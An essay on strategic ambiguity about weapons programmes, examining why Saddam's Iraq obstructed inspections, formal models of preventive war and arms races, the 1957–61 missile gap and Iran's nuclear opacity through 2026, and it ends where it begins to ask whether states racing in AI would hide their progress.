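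According to the theory, summarised in one section's heading, possession of such weapons, "Real or Imagined", acts as a deterrent. Saddam credited his survival to chemical weapons and had since destroyed them, so he had an obvious reason to let his neighbours think he still had some. But the chapter's main finding about Iran concerns weapons he hoped to have later. He could have wanted those without pretending to have any now, and pretending could even have hindered him by prolonging the sanctions that prevented him from rebuilding.

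The Iraqi Perspectives Project, a US military study by Kevin Woods and colleagues (2006), contains something closer to direct testimony. Ali Hasan al-Majid, Saddam's cousin, recalled that someone at a meeting of the Revolutionary Command Council asked Saddam about the weapons. Saddam replied that Iraq had none, but he refused to remove all doubt because that might encourage Israel to attack. If the story is accurate, Saddam was deliberately opaque, but the enemy he named was Israel, not Iran. But Majid was a poor witness. The Iraq Survey Group found that he spoke colourfully and at length without giving substantial information, and he denied any part in the chemical attacks on the Kurds that earned him the nickname "Chemical Ali".

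The best-known evidence comes from Saddam himself. In a speech in June 2000, he said that nobody could expect Iraq to give up its rifle and keep only a sword while its neighbour had a rifle. After American troops captured him in December 2003, George Piro, an Arabic-speaking FBI agent, led his questioning. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) lists 20 formal interviews and five casual conversations between February and June 2004. In a casual conversation on 11 June, Piro asked him what the speech had meant.

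According to the FBI's *Desert Spider* (2004) file, Saddam said the speech had a regional purpose and an operational one. Regionally, Iraq "could not appear weak to its enemies, especially Iran", and "must appear able to defend itself". Operationally, he wanted to show that Iraq had complied with the UN by destroying its weapons. The two purposes are hard to reconcile if appearing strong meant appearing to have chemical weapons, because the speech would have had to suggest that Iraq had kept them while also showing that it had not.

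Saddam also told Piro that the threat from Iran was the main reason he had not let the inspectors return after 1998. He had worried more about "Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses and vulnerabilities" than about American retaliation, because Iraq could absorb another American air strike. He said inspectors would have "directly identified to the Iranians where to inflict maximum damage". Pointing to his arm, he explained that a blow to the forearm does less harm than one to the elbow or wrist, which disables the whole arm.

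### Seeming armed and hiding weakness

Many readers took this as a confession that Saddam had bluffed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Saddam Hussein lied about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2009) reported that he had encouraged belief in Iraqi weapons because he feared looking weak to Iran. The FBI had already gone further in a 2008 summary, which listed among his revelations that he "misled the world into believing that he had weapons of mass destruction" in the months before the war.

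The record of 11 June shows that Saddam wanted to hide weaknesses, but it contains no admission that he wanted to seem armed with chemical or biological weapons. Any state at risk of attack tries to conceal where its command posts are and which units are short of ammunition, whether it has a large chemical arsenal or is known to have none. Saddam's comparison with the elbow and the wrist is about targets of this kind, so he appears to have been describing ordinary military secrecy.

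The first part of his answer supports the theory better. Perhaps the weakness he most wanted to hide was that he no longer had chemical weapons, and refusing inspections would have concealed this and left Iran in doubt. The phrase about appearing able to defend Iraq could mean this, but could equally refer to tanks and soldiers. A month earlier, on 13 May, Piro had suggested to him that the speech sounded like an admission that Iraq had the weapons. Saddam replied that he had meant the whole region should disarm, and asked for a copy of the speech so that he could clarify it.

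Iraq's official position was that it had disarmed. It no longer had the weapons, though its account of its past weapons programmes was inaccurate. If Saddam was practising strategic opacity, he did it by truthfully denying that Iraq had the weapons while preventing others from verifying the denial. But his refusal of inspections is not enough by itself to establish his motive.

It is also uncertain how urgently Iraq needed to deter Iran. *Regime Strategic Intent* found that senior Iraqis regarded Iran as their principal enemy, but that none described it as an imminent danger between 1991 and 2003. They expected to see Iranian troops massing well before an invasion. They judged that Iraqi border units could survive the first two waves without using banned weapons, but that Iran would then overrun them. Some believed other countries would intervene, and Saddam thought the United States would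 do so to protect the oilfields. One senior official said that the threat was real but that Saddam exaggerated it.

Doubt about Iraq's weapons did not stop every Iranian attack. In April 2001, more than two years after the inspectors left, Iran fired over 60 missiles at a base of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group that Saddam sheltered. A limited strike on exiles is very different from an invasion, so it is weak evidence of whether Iranian leaders would have hesitated before a larger war.

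### Inspectors as spies

One rival explanation is that Saddam obstructed inspectors to protect himself. After Kamil's defection, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had concealed its programmes. The investigation led to military sites, palaces and the Special Security Organization, which had helped to hide weapons documents and also guarded Saddam. Inspectors tracing the documents would also learn about the guards, their communications and their routines.

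Saddam took great care to protect himself. His security service ran a laboratory to test his food. Even the commander of the force that guarded his palaces needed written permission to enter one. Saddam told Piro that an enemy could easily have killed Iraq's leaders if they had only two places to meet, but would struggle to find them among 20 palaces.

Saddam had reason to suspect the inspectors. UNSCOM depended on foreign governments for intelligence, including those of Israel and the United States, and the United States had backed a failed plot against him in the mid-1990s. Iraqi agents listened to the inspectors' supposedly secure telephone calls and obtained copies of their faxes. By early 1998 at the latest, they knew that UNSCOM was working with Israeli intelligence. In January 1999 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy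 on Iraq. Even if the inspectors were sincere about disarmament, they could supply information that would help someone bomb him.

This explanation fits the confrontations of 1996–98 well, because they were largely about access to sensitive sites. It also fits what Saddam told Piro about inspectors guiding an enemy's attacks, although he named Iran as the enemy. It explains less well why Iraq made false declarations in 1991, before UNSCOM had started to examine his security service. It also does not explain why officials concealed how much rocket propellant they had once made, since protecting the president did not require this.

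### Subordinates who feared to disclose

The scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer focuses on the officials below Saddam. Her "cheater's dilemma", as Pauly summarises it, is that a regime that has organised a deception may be unable to end it. Iraq's bureaucracy was fragmented, and officials who had spent years hiding things feared that a new disclosure would anger Saddam even if he had authorised it. Officials ordered to cooperate could therefore give partial answers, which convinced inspectors that the deception was continuing.

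Officials had reason to be afraid. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister for military industry from 1997, told the Iraq Survey Group that arguing against Saddam's stated position in a meeting "would be suicide". Saddam described a similar problem to Piro on 13 May, saying that loyal officials had found it hard to be suddenly told to open their files to outsiders, so compliance "took time and occurred in steps". This account suited him because it shifted blame to his subordinates. But it also fits the piecemeal disclosures, which are hard to explain as one person's plan.

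### No relief in return

Pauly accepts Braut-Hegghammer's argument but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. His explanation begins with what the United States was offering. A threat can change a government's behaviour only if the government believes that giving in will spare it. This is hard to make believable, because the more credible a threat becomes, the less credible the promise not to carry it out. Pauly calls this problem the assurance dilemma.

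A hypothetical example shows how this could lead an unarmed state to refuse inspections. Suppose sanctions reduce a government's payoff by 10 and intrusive inspections reduce it by another 2. If full cooperation would end the sanctions with probability *q*, the expected gain from cooperating is 10*q* − 2, which is positive only when *q* is above one in five. A government that puts the chance at one in ten will refuse inspectors even if it has nothing to hide and no neighbour to deter.

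Recordings of Saddam's meetings show him becoming steadily more pessimistic about sanctions relief. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread". In early 1995 the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, predicted that once Washington ran out of technical excuses, it would refuse to lift sanctions for political reasons. His prediction proved right in March 1997, when Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. By then Saddam had told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

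Disclosure could also hurt Iraq. Kamil's revelations and the papers from the chicken farm were the fullest account that Iraq had given, and they surprised the UN. The CIA concluded in 2004 that these disclosures had strengthened the Western view of Iraq as a "successful and efficient deceiver". Iraqi leaders had feared that each new admission would give the Americans another reason to punish Iraq and embarrass the French and Russians who were arguing for sanctions relief.

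Pauly writes that he found "no new evidence" for the idea that Saddam wanted to deter regional rivals or rebels at home. He argues that Saddam's behavior makes sense without either audience. That is a reason to prefer the simpler account, but governments often have more than one motive. Saddam could have expected no reward for cooperating and still have been pleased that Iran remained unsure.

### How well do the explanations fit?

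The explanations lead to different expectations about when Iraq would disclose information and how it would react to the threat of invasion.

| Explanation | When Iraq should disclose | What it should do when invasion threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterrence by doubt** | Seldom, and never completely | Give up the doubt only if it fears the United States more than Iran |
| **Regime security** | When this does not expose Saddam's protection | Admit inspectors once invasion is a greater danger than spying |
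| **Cheater's dilemma** | In fits and starts, as officials dare | Try to cooperate but give incomplete answers |
| **Assurance dilemma** | When the other side already knows the facts | Refuse, because it expects an attack anyway |

The timing of the disclosures mostly supports Pauly's account. In 1991 Iraq admitted to a planned centrifuge plant and a weapons research site after inspectors produced evidence about them. The clearest case came in August 1995, when Kamil fled. Within a week, an Iraqi official had drawn up a report on which secrets Kamil knew and which of them Iraq had already declared, and the government then disclosed the rest. Iran's strength had not changed that week, but the UN and the United States were about to learn more about Iraq's secrets.

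An earlier concession fits poorly with the explanation that Iraq cultivated doubt to deter Iran. In November 1993, after resisting for two years, Iraq accepted long-term UN monitoring of important sites because it hoped that sanctions would end at once. Permanent monitors would have made it harder to keep Iran guessing. The break in 1998 is less informative, since all four explanations can account for it. Pauly's explanation can rely on Albright's speech the year before, which could have influenced the decision, but not on the Iraq Liberation Act, which made overthrowing Saddam official American policy. Congress passed the act in October, two months after Iraq had stopped cooperating.

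Iraqi leaders' statements at the time also differ from those they made in prison. In the recorded meetings that Pauly quotes, they discuss sanctions, inspectors and divisions in the Security Council, and nobody proposes keeping Iran in doubt. Shortly before the final break in 1998, Saddam told his colleagues he feared they might think he still had hidden weapons. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he said. His main concern in that meeting was that Iraq had met 95 per cent of the UN's demands and might spend another ten years on the rest.

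The prison statements deserve less weight. Saddam was a captive of the United States and had reason to present himself as a bulwark against Iran, their shared enemy. In the same conversation, he told Piro that he would have sought a security agreement with Washington once sanctions ended. The FBI's records are also agents' summaries, so the exact wording may not be his. Other prisoners were worried about prosecution, and the Iraq Survey Group noticed that many blamed people who were dead or had fled.

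But the recordings also leave a gap after 1998, the year of the latest meeting that Pauly quotes. For later years he relies mainly on memoirs, interviews and American assessments. Saddam's remarks to Piro about refusing inspectors concern those same years. Even loyal aides said that Saddam shared his thoughts with few people, so he may have told nobody if he decided after 1998 that Iran's uncertainty was useful.

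It is also unclear what Saddam thought Washington knew. Some Iraqis assumed the Americans knew the truth and were using the weapons as an excuse. After the war, captured scientists were surprised when a former US inspector tried to settle old discrepancies in Iraq's accounts, because they had never believed the concern was genuine. If Saddam also thought the Americans knew the truth, he had little reason to offer proof. He could also have thought that doubt would deter Iran without misleading the United States. Yet he told Piro that he had let the inspectors return in 2002 partly to counter a British report whose inaccurate intelligence was guiding American decisions, which implies that by then he thought Washington was mistaken. Both views may have existed within his government.

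Iraq's conduct in 2002 is the hardest evidence for Pauly to explain. His theory predicts that a government expecting an attack whatever it did would keep inspectors out. But Iraq let them in, and Hans Blix, who led the new UN inspectorate, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and provide people to interview. Pauly acknowledges that his theory fails this test, but adds that Iraq had little left to concede.

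Evidence from the same months also counts against the FBI's claim that Saddam was misleading the world on the eve of the war. About three months before the invasion, he told his senior commanders that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. They were stunned, according to a March 2006 *New York Times* article by Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor, reprinted in immelman.us' *FBI: Saddam Feared Iran More Than U.S. Attack*. So even generals had been in doubt, though this could have been a by-product of secrecy and does not show that Saddam had planned it as a message to Iran. But if he had wanted Iranian spies to hear that Iraq was armed, his officers' doubt would have been useful, and telling them the truth would have been a risk.

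Deterring Iran through doubt is most plausible as a secondary motive between late 1998 and late 2002. Saddam did not believe an invasion was likely in those years, so keeping Iran unsure seemed to involve little danger. He readmitted the inspectors once he thought an invasion was likely, which suggests that he had never considered Iran's doubt worth a war with the United States. He remained somewhat reluctant to cooperate. His vice president, Taha Yasin Ramadan, said that Saddam was dissatisfied with the concessions his officials were making to the UN in 2002 and appointed his son Qusay to watch over them. Fear of Iran, fear of spies and wounded pride could each explain this reluctance.

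For the earlier years, the other three explanations are better supported by the evidence and largely compatible with one another. Officials first hid past programmes to escape punishment, then found it hard to correct the record. As the inspectors moved closer to Saddam's guards, he had more to fear from inspections and less hope of gaining anything by cooperating.

### The burden of proof

Whatever its motives, Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed. Resolution 687 had placed the burden of proof on Iraq from the start by requiring it to declare its weapons and give them up under international supervision. Full sanctions relief required the Security Council's approval, which the United States could veto. After the disclosures of 1995, Aziz told Saddam that it was now established that Iraq had produced 200 biological bombs, and "we must prove that they have been destroyed".

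By then Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence. The CIA later concluded that secretly destroying the weapons and records had left the government "unable to provide convincing proof". Inspectors could compare what Iraq had made or imported with what it could show it had used or destroyed, but a gap in the accounts could mean hidden weapons, missing paperwork or bad bookkeeping.

Resolution 1441 made these gaps more dangerous. It found Iraq already in material breach of its obligations, offered it a final opportunity to comply, and gave it 30 days to submit a full and accurate declaration. False statements or omissions, combined with a failure to cooperate, would count as a further breach. Iraq could not comply by handing over weapons it no longer had, so it had to explain what had happened to them, but it had burned the documents it needed or never written them.

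Analysts' conclusions then depended heavily on how they expected a disarmed Iraq to behave. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Iraq is armed, and that an armed Iraq would fail to account for its old weapons nine times in ten. If the analyst assumes a disarmed Iraq would fail only twice in ten, Iraq's failure raises the probability that it is armed to 87 per cent. If the analyst realises that a disarmed Iraq without records would fail eight times in ten, the same failure raises it only to about 63 per cent.

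American leaders made something like the first assumption. Years later, President George W. Bush still wondered, if Saddam had no weapons, "why on earth would he subject himself to a war". Vice President Dick Cheney concluded from Kamil's defection that defectors often revealed more than inspectors did. On that view, inspectors who found nothing had been looking in the wrong places. Cheney overlooked the fact that after Kamil fled, the Iraqi government had handed over most of what it had been hiding.

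### How much of the war does doubt explain?

The unresolved record gave the American government a sincere reason for alarm and a public argument for a preventive attack, but it did not determine the decision to invade. In April 2002, seven months before Resolution 1441, Bush said in an interview, "I have made up my mind that Saddam needs to go." In July his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told the diplomat Richard Haass not to waste his breath on Iraq because the president had already decided. In March 2003 Bush privately maintained that American troops would enter Iraq even if Saddam left the country.

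Pauly concludes that Saddam could have done nothing to prevent the invasion. That is plausible for the last few weeks before it. In February 2003 an Iraqi official told Blix over dinner, "You cannot help us, because this war is going to happen." Pauly's conclusion is less certain for 2002 as a whole. In February 2002 Bush speculated that Saddam might change if he thought the United States would overthrow him, and as late as January 2003 Bush still spoke of war as probable. By then other pressures were building. Rice argued that the United States had to follow through on its threat, and the Pentagon warned that it could not keep its forces ready through the summer heat.

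Doubt about the weapons probably mattered most to people who did not already want to remove Saddam, such as undecided legislators and allied governments. Without that doubt, Bush would have needed other grounds to persuade them to support a war. The United States had wanted Saddam gone since at least 1998 but had not invaded.

Iraq's best chance to prove it had disarmed came in 1991, when the weapons still existed and inspectors could have watched their destruction. On 13 February 2004 Saddam admitted to the FBI that it had been a mistake to destroy some of them without UN supervision. He said Iraq had not wanted to wait for the inspectors and pay their expenses. When Piro's team asked whether it had also been a mistake not to disclose everything, he answered, "That's a very good question", then complained about how the UN had drafted the resolution.

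## When does doubt provoke an attack or an arms race?

A government can launch a preventive attack without being sure that its target is arming, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that a rival is arming, and that it would lose *L* if the rival succeeded and *C* in a war to stop it. It expects to lose *pL* by waiting, so it attacks if *pL* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 100 and *C* is 20, it attacks whenever it puts the probability above 20 per cent. At 25 per cent, for example, it goes to war even though it thinks the rival is probably not arming.

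Doubt about whether a state already has finished weapons can deter an attack, because the state could use them against the attacker. Unfinished weapons pose no such risk, and a higher chance that they are on the way makes an attack more attractive. Outsiders often cannot tell how far a weapons programme has got, so the state's silence may deter and provoke an attack at the same time.

### Why attack a state that may not be arming?

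The condition takes the attacker's belief as given. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, explain how that belief can settle at a dangerous level. Scholars had thought that large, rapid shifts in power caused by economic growth were enough to cause preventive wars. Debs and Monteiro point out that most such shifts come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and there is peace. If they can't, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

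A simplified example, with hypothetical numbers, shows how. The strong state again loses 100 if the target arms and 20 by going to war. Weapons are worth 40 to the target and cost 10 to build. If the strong state attacks, the target loses 40 and any weapons programme is destroyed. If the strong state can see everything, it would attack a target that armed, leaving the target with −50, so the target doesn't arm and there is no war.

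Now suppose that the strong state's spies catch only one weapons programme in four. If the strong state attacked only when its spies found something, arming would be worthwhile. The target would gain 30 three times out of four and lose 50 the rest of the time, an average gain of 10. But if every target armed, the strong state would attack even when its spies found nothing. The two sides reach a balance when a quarter of targets arm and the strong state attacks half of the targets on which it has no evidence. When the spies find nothing, there is then still a 20 per cent chance that the target is arming, exactly the level at which war becomes worthwhile.

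Four in five of the attacks made without evidence therefore hit a state that was not arming. The strong state knows this, and its mistakes don't come from bad reasoning or panic. Better analysts with the same evidence would make just as many.

| Change to the example | Belief needed for an attack | Attacks without evidence that hit a state that is not arming |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 20% | 80% |
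| **The rival's weapons would do twice the damage** | 10% | 90% |
| **War costs twice as much** | 40% | 60% |
| **An attack stops the programme only four times in five** | 25% | 75% |

Mistaken attacks thus make up a larger share when the feared weapon is more damaging, war does less harm and an attack is more likely to work. Intelligence matters too, but it does not have to be perfect. If the spies caught only one programme in ten, the strong state would attack 69 per cent of the time without evidence. Once they catch more than 37.5 per cent of programmes, arming is no longer worthwhile, and the strong state has nothing to fear when they find nothing.

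The example leaves out the possibility that the target could prove it is harmless. The strong state does not want to attack a harmless country, so a harmless country that could easily prove it was harmless would do so. Doubt leads to war in this way only if the target cannot prove it, as Iraq could not, or has some other reason to refuse.

### Fear that spreads

In the cases so far, only one side has been afraid. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) considers two countries that choose simultaneously between a peaceful action and a hostile one, such as entering a disputed territory or buying weapons. Each country knows how much it would lose by acting aggressively, but not how much the other would lose by doing so. The doubt is therefore about the other's willingness to be aggressive, though a hidden arsenal can cause that doubt.

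Suppose a country gains 10 if it alone is hostile and loses 50 if it alone is peaceful. Hostility also has a cost, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 40. One country in four has a cost below 10 and will be hostile whatever the other does. A country with a cost of 15 would rather have peace. But if it is peaceful, it faces a one-in-four chance of losing 50, an average loss of 12.5. If it is hostile, it loses 15 but has a three-in-four chance of gaining 10, an average loss of 7.5, so it will be hostile too.

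The same reasoning applies to every country with a cost below 20, so half of all countries become hostile. That frightens countries with costs up to 30 into becoming hostile too, and their hostility frightens the rest. Every country ends up hostile, although three in four would have stayed peaceful if they had been sure the other side would too. If costs ranged up to 100 instead, the spiral would stop with about 17 per cent of countries hostile, because some countries' costs would be too high for fear to make them hostile.

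Talking can help peaceful countries trust each other if very aggressive countries are rare. As in Baliga and Sjöström's mixed inspections equilibrium, the tough messages come from the middle of the range, here from countries that badly want to know what the other will do. An outside extremist who profits from conflict can make matters worse with an aggressive statement that each side expects the other to act on. With costs ranging up to 100, such a statement raises the chance that the opposing country is hostile from 17 per cent to 50 per cent.

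All this depends on one side's hostility making the other more hostile. In some disputes it makes the other side back down, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Uncertainty can then keep the peace, because a greedy country holds back when it thinks its opponent might fight.

### Greedy and fearful attackers

Baliga and Sjöström apply this contrast to weapons inspections. As in their earlier model, a small country may acquire weapons and a big power may attack it. A greedy big power wants the small country's resources and attacks if that country is probably unarmed. A fearful one worries that the weapons will reach terrorists and attacks if the country is probably armed.

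If the small country knew that it faced a greedy power, it would display any weapons it had, so silence would reveal that it had none. If it knew that it faced a fearful power and had no weapons, it would let inspectors confirm this, so silence would reveal that it was armed. Doubt about its weapons lasts only if the small country does not know which kind of power it faces, or if it faces several opponents of different kinds.

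Suppose a greedy power attacks a small country when it thinks the chance that the country has weapons is below 30 per cent, and a fearful power attacks when it thinks the chance is above 60 per cent. The country can then invest just enough to have a 30 per cent chance of acquiring weapons, refuse inspections and avoid attack by either. With forced inspections, the greedy power would attack if inspectors found nothing, and the fearful one would attack if they found weapons. But if the greedy power attacks below 60 per cent and the fearful one above 30 per cent, no level of doubt deters both, and between 30 and 60 per cent both attack.

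The peaceful result depends on the strong assumption that the big power sees how much the small country invests and is unsure only whether the investment has succeeded. In Baliga and Sjöström's earlier model the investment was hidden, and Debs and Monteiro's argument depends on its being hard to detect. A government can hardly keep a rival's suspicion within a safe range if the rival has to guess the size of the programme.

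### The missile gap of 1957–61

When war would be ruinous, a government that fears a rival's weapons can build its own instead of attacking. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and in November 1959 he claimed that a single plant had produced 250 in a year.

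American intelligence had few ways to check how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Its estimates in 1957 and 1958 allowed for about 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Photographs from U-2 spy planes showed no sign of deployment on that scale, but they covered only part of the country, and President Dwight Eisenhower would not reveal the flights to answer his critics. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, American analysts used satellite photographs to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union had deployed about four intercontinental missiles.

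By then the United States had sped up its own missile programmes. Soon after taking office, Kennedy ordered more Polaris submarines and faster production of the Minuteman missile, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Doubt about Soviet strength made the build-up easier to justify, but it was not the only cause. Eisenhower had started both programmes, the armed services competed for missiles, and the build-up continued after the gap had disappeared.

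Khrushchev's claims were a bluff rather than strategic opacity, though Soviet secrecy sustained the bluff by making it hard to check. It may have gained him some prestige for a few years, but it also left him further behind the United States than before. In October 1961 the American government announced that it was well ahead. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to catch up.

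### What inspectors lost sight of in Iran

Iran is the most recent case in which doubt about a weapons programme has coincided with the threat of preventive attack. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn them for their safety.

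Inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The table compares what they knew then with what they could establish by November 2026. Most of the figures come from the IAEA's report to its board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

| | Last known position | November 2026 |
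|---|---|---|
| **Uranium enriched to 60 per cent** | An estimated 440.9 kg, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Location and condition unverified |
| **Less enriched uranium** | 8,599.6 kg in gas form | Whereabouts unknown |
| **New enrichment plant at Isfahan** | Declared on 12 June 2025, with a first inspection due the next day | Never inspected, and the agency does not know exactly where it is |
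| **Centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium** | No access to the workshops since February 2021 | Number unknown |

A bomb normally needs uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. The 60 per cent material would need little further enrichment to reach that level, and could supply about ten bombs. The agency aims to check such material every month because a state could quickly divert enough for a bomb.

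Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where its stock of nuclear material is. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that it was buried under the rubble of the bombed sites. But Iran had told the IAEA on 13 June 2025 that it was taking "special measures" to protect the material, and satellite images and leaked intelligence suggested that it might have moved much of the stock before the bombing, according to Long War Journal's *Iran threatens nuclear weaponization ambitions* (2025). The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that in June 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, described a "widespread impression" that the stock was still near the Isfahan plant.

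### Is Iran's silence a policy?

Iranian officials blame the war for Iran not performing its safeguards obligations. Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador, told the IAEA's board in September, in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, that Iran had not suspended its obligations and was "simply unable to perform them". He argued that no country could open facilities to inspectors during military operations, and that the agency itself had left for safety reasons.

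Iran's conduct before the second war partly supports him. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that by 27 February 2026 inspectors had visited every facility that the 2025 attacks had spared, except an unfinished power station that held no nuclear material. A government trying to create as much doubt as possible would probably not have let them in.

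The war is a weaker explanation for Iran's failure to provide paperwork. Iran owed the agency a written report on the bombed facilities and their uranium, which it could have sent without letting anyone into a dangerous site. In Cairo in September 2025, it agreed to send one. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the agency reported two months later that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, after the agency's board passed a resolution against Iran. In February the agency offered to review the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran, again without success. The agency had also lost access to the centrifuge workshops more than four years before the bombing began.

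Iran had a military reason to withhold the report, since a list of its uranium's locations could help an enemy choose targets. In February it told the agency that, while threats continued, normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". The fear of leaks grew in November, when the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Saddam Hussein gave the FBI a similar reason for keeping inspectors out. A state that hides its vulnerable sites also creates doubt about its weapons, even unintentionally.

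Others think the doubt is deliberate. Weeks after the 2025 war, the researcher Mohammad Bayat said in Al Jazeera's *الذكرى الـ10 للاتفاق.. الغموض النووي ورقة إيران الجديدة لمواجهة الغرب* that Tehran had adopted a "policy of nuclear ambiguity", with Israel as the clearest model. In *Is Tehran actually holding any cards?*, Michaelson described uncertainty about the uranium as Iran's main bargaining chip in the February 2026 talks, when the head of its atomic agency offered to dilute the stock in return for sanctions relief.

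*اینک نوبت ابهام هستهای است* ("Now it is the turn of nuclear ambiguity"), an opinion article in the Iranian newspaper Javan, makes the most explicit argument for opacity. It proposes that Iran neither openly seek a bomb nor promise never to have one, and that it stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty while quietly ceasing to cooperate with inspectors. It argues that the resulting uncertainty would deter attack. Much of this resembles what Iran was already doing, but the article urges a change of doctrine, which suggests that its author did not think ambiguity was already the government's doctrine.

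Iranian officials have also left the country's intentions unclear. In October 2025 Mahmoud Reza Aghamiri, a nuclear scientist who heads a university in Tehran, said that Iran could build a bomb and that the supreme leader's religious ruling against one could change. Sharifi reports in *With War In Limbo, Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear* that a year later, lawmakers and security officials were openly calling for a bomb. Foreign governments cannot easily tell whether they speak for the leadership or only for themselves. These are the conditions in which Baliga and Sjöström's extremist can do damage.

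War created most of the doubt about Iran's uranium, but Iran has since chosen to preserve some of that doubt, so its silence counts as strategic opacity. It is unknown whether Iran stays silent mainly to deter, to bargain or to protect its sites, and its own officials may disagree about the reason. They may not even know how much of the uranium survived.

### What followed in 2026

Doubt did not protect Iran from attack. In early February the IAEA saw regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, and asked to inspect them, but Iran refused. American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February and planned technical discussions for the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

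President Donald Trump has long said that the purpose of the strikes was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The missing uranium made that argument easier to make, because nobody could show that Iran was not using it. But the killing of Khamenei in the first strikes suggests wider aims than destroying a stockpile, and Israel had also wanted the talks to cover Iran's missiles and its armed allies. It is therefore hard to say how much doubt about the uranium contributed to the attack.

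Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 even though inspectors knew the size of Iran's declared uranium stock almost to the kilogram, which complicates the case that openness would have been safer. Javan concludes that openness merely gave the enemy a list of targets. That goes too far, because Iran had not resolved the agency's questions about undeclared material and was accumulating uranium that had no convincing civilian use. Precise information calms a fearful rival only if the news is good, and what the inspectors could verify was alarming.

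The heaviest fighting ended in April, and the two sides signed a memorandum in Islamabad in June. In it, Iran agreed to dilute its enriched uranium, according to CNA's *With its new leverage over the Strait of Hormuz*. Najafi accused the United States of resuming its attacks three weeks later. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. By October Washington was reportedly considering strikes on Pickaxe Mountain, a deep underground site to which American and Israeli officials said Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges. Grossi reported on 13 November that his agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Iran says it has not abandoned its treaty obligations, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*, but it refuses to discuss a return to normal monitoring while the threats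 continue.

The war may also have made further attacks easier to justify. For a government already at war, one more strike adds little to the harm it faces. If that added harm falls from 20 to 5 while the feared loss stays at 100, a 5 per cent suspicion is enough to justify a strike.

### When doubt deters and when it provokes

The preventive-attack condition can be extended to cover both effects. Let *r* be the chance that the target already has usable weapons, *R* the extra damage they would do to an attacker, and *e* the chance that an attack would stop a programme still under way. A fearful government attacks if *epL* exceeds *C* + *rR*. Suppose *L* is 100, *C* is 20 and *R* is 200. If an attack is sure to work and the target certainly has no weapons yet, the government attacks if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the target is arming. A 10 per cent chance that the target already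 has weapons raises that threshold to 40 per cent. If the attack also has only a 50 per cent chance of working, the threshold is 80 per cent.

Doubt is most likely to deter an attack when it concerns weapons a state may already have. Few of Israel's enemies can believe that an attack would stop it from becoming a nuclear power, whereas the United States and Israel justified bombing Iran by pointing to the weapons it might build. A state that is known to be unarmed but suspected of arming risks attack without having the weapons to deter it.

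Doubt about a programme's location can protect it even when doubt about its existence does not, because an attacker needs to know where to strike. Hiding uranium may have helped Iran this way. The benefit shrinks once rivals settle on a likely site, such as the tunnels at Isfahan or Pickaxe Mountain.

The attacker's motive matters as much as what it knows. Doubt about the target's capabilities may deter a greedy attacker, but it makes a fearful one more likely to attack unless suspicion stays low. A government that faces both kinds of enemy, or cannot tell which it faces, may have no safe level of doubt.

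Where both sides can destroy each other, war would do so much damage that hardly any suspicion justifies an attack. Doubt can still start an arms race if each side builds more weapons in response to strength the other might have, especially if it plans for the highest estimate it cannot rule out. A rival's boasts raise that estimate. Doubt is less likely to start a race when new weapons are expensive, or when a state can get reliable information about its rival before it has to order weapons. American satellites began to photograph Soviet missile sites only in August 1960, almost three years after Sputnik.

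## Would states racing in AI want rivals unsure of their progress?

Satellites could settle the argument about Soviet missiles because launch sites are large and fixed. An AI model is a computer file, and a photograph of the data centre that holds it does not show how capable the model is. A government whose country had the world's best system could therefore keep its rivals uncertain for longer than Khrushchev did. Whether it would want to depends on which part of its progress it is hiding, how far ahead it is, and what its rivals would do if they knew.

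### What could a state hide?

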